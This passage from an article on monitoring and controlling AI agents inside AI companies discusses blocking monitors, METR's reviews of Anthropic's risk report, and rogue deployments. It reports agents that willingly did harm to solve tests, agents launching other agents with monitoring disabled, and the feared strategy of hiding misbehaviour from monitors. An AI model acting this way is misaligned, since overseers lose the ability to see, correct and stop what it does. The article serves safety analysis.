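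Most of the disclosed incidents did little harm. The police system filtered out the false tip, and the deleted jobs were a nuisance for Anthropic. But the agents doing such work now have access to training runs and sensitive computers, so the harm so far may have been small partly by luck.

### Blocking the act

If harm comes too quickly for people to respond, an oversight system has to stop the act before it happens. After the July incidents, Anthropic built software that monitors its models' tests in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar system to its training environments, adjusted to avoid rewarding models for evading it. By the end of August, some high-risk environments had yet to receive a manual review or a newer version.

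Blocking is harder to get right than flagging, because a false alarm stops somebody's work. If Anthropic blocked everything its offline monitors flag, it would interrupt about 100,000 tasks a week, most of them presumably harmless. A blocking system therefore has to target a narrower set of acts, leaving the rest to be found afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues add that blocking monitors generally stop one action at a time, so an agent can then look for another way to reach the same goal. Ending the whole task, as Anthropic's new software does, prevents this but loses more work.

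OpenAI has gone further at least once and paused an internal deployment while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises both the pause and the decision to disclose it. But he rejects monitoring as a lasting solution for models that will get around restrictions to finish a task, because they will also get better at doing so. The companies could agree with him. Anthropic, for example, describes containment and monitoring as a way to catch dangerous actions, which leaves open why a model takes them.

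### What has happened and what people fear

Most of the evidence so far involves agents that pursued an assigned task too far. Anthropic's preliminary investigation of its July incidents points to two failures. The models may have explained away signs that they were connected to the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to solve a test. The test setup contributed to both failures. An agent could fail in either way without knowing or caring how many people read transcripts.

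The fear is that an agent will take this into account and keep its worst behaviour for work that nobody monitors, or hide it among thousands of harmless flags. None of the incidents above shows an agent doing so. The nearest is a case that Pistillo and colleagues mention, in which OpenAI's agents launched other agents with monitoring disabled. That is a serious failure whatever the reason, but it doesn't establish that the agents were trying to hide something. In May 2026, METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without the company's knowledge or control.

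Wider monitoring coverage and more staff will catch more of the reckless behaviour seen so far, because that behaviour doesn't change in response to them. Against a strategic agent, they help only to the extent that they remove places where it can act unnoticed. But the gaps that let honest failures go undetected for months would be just as useful to a strategic agent, so closing them is worthwhile whether agents are reckless or strategic.

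### METR's verdict

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents, though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Three METR researchers then reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to how the models had been trained.

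The researchers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions.

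METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, with much greater access to company data. It dealt with a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A judgement that the risk is low because models have limited abilities has to be reassessed with every stronger model. Pistillo and colleagues cite another METR estimate, that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. To argue instead that safeguards keep the risk low, companies will have to show how often the whole chain, from monitor to human reviewer, catches a harmful act, and how quickly somebody stops it.
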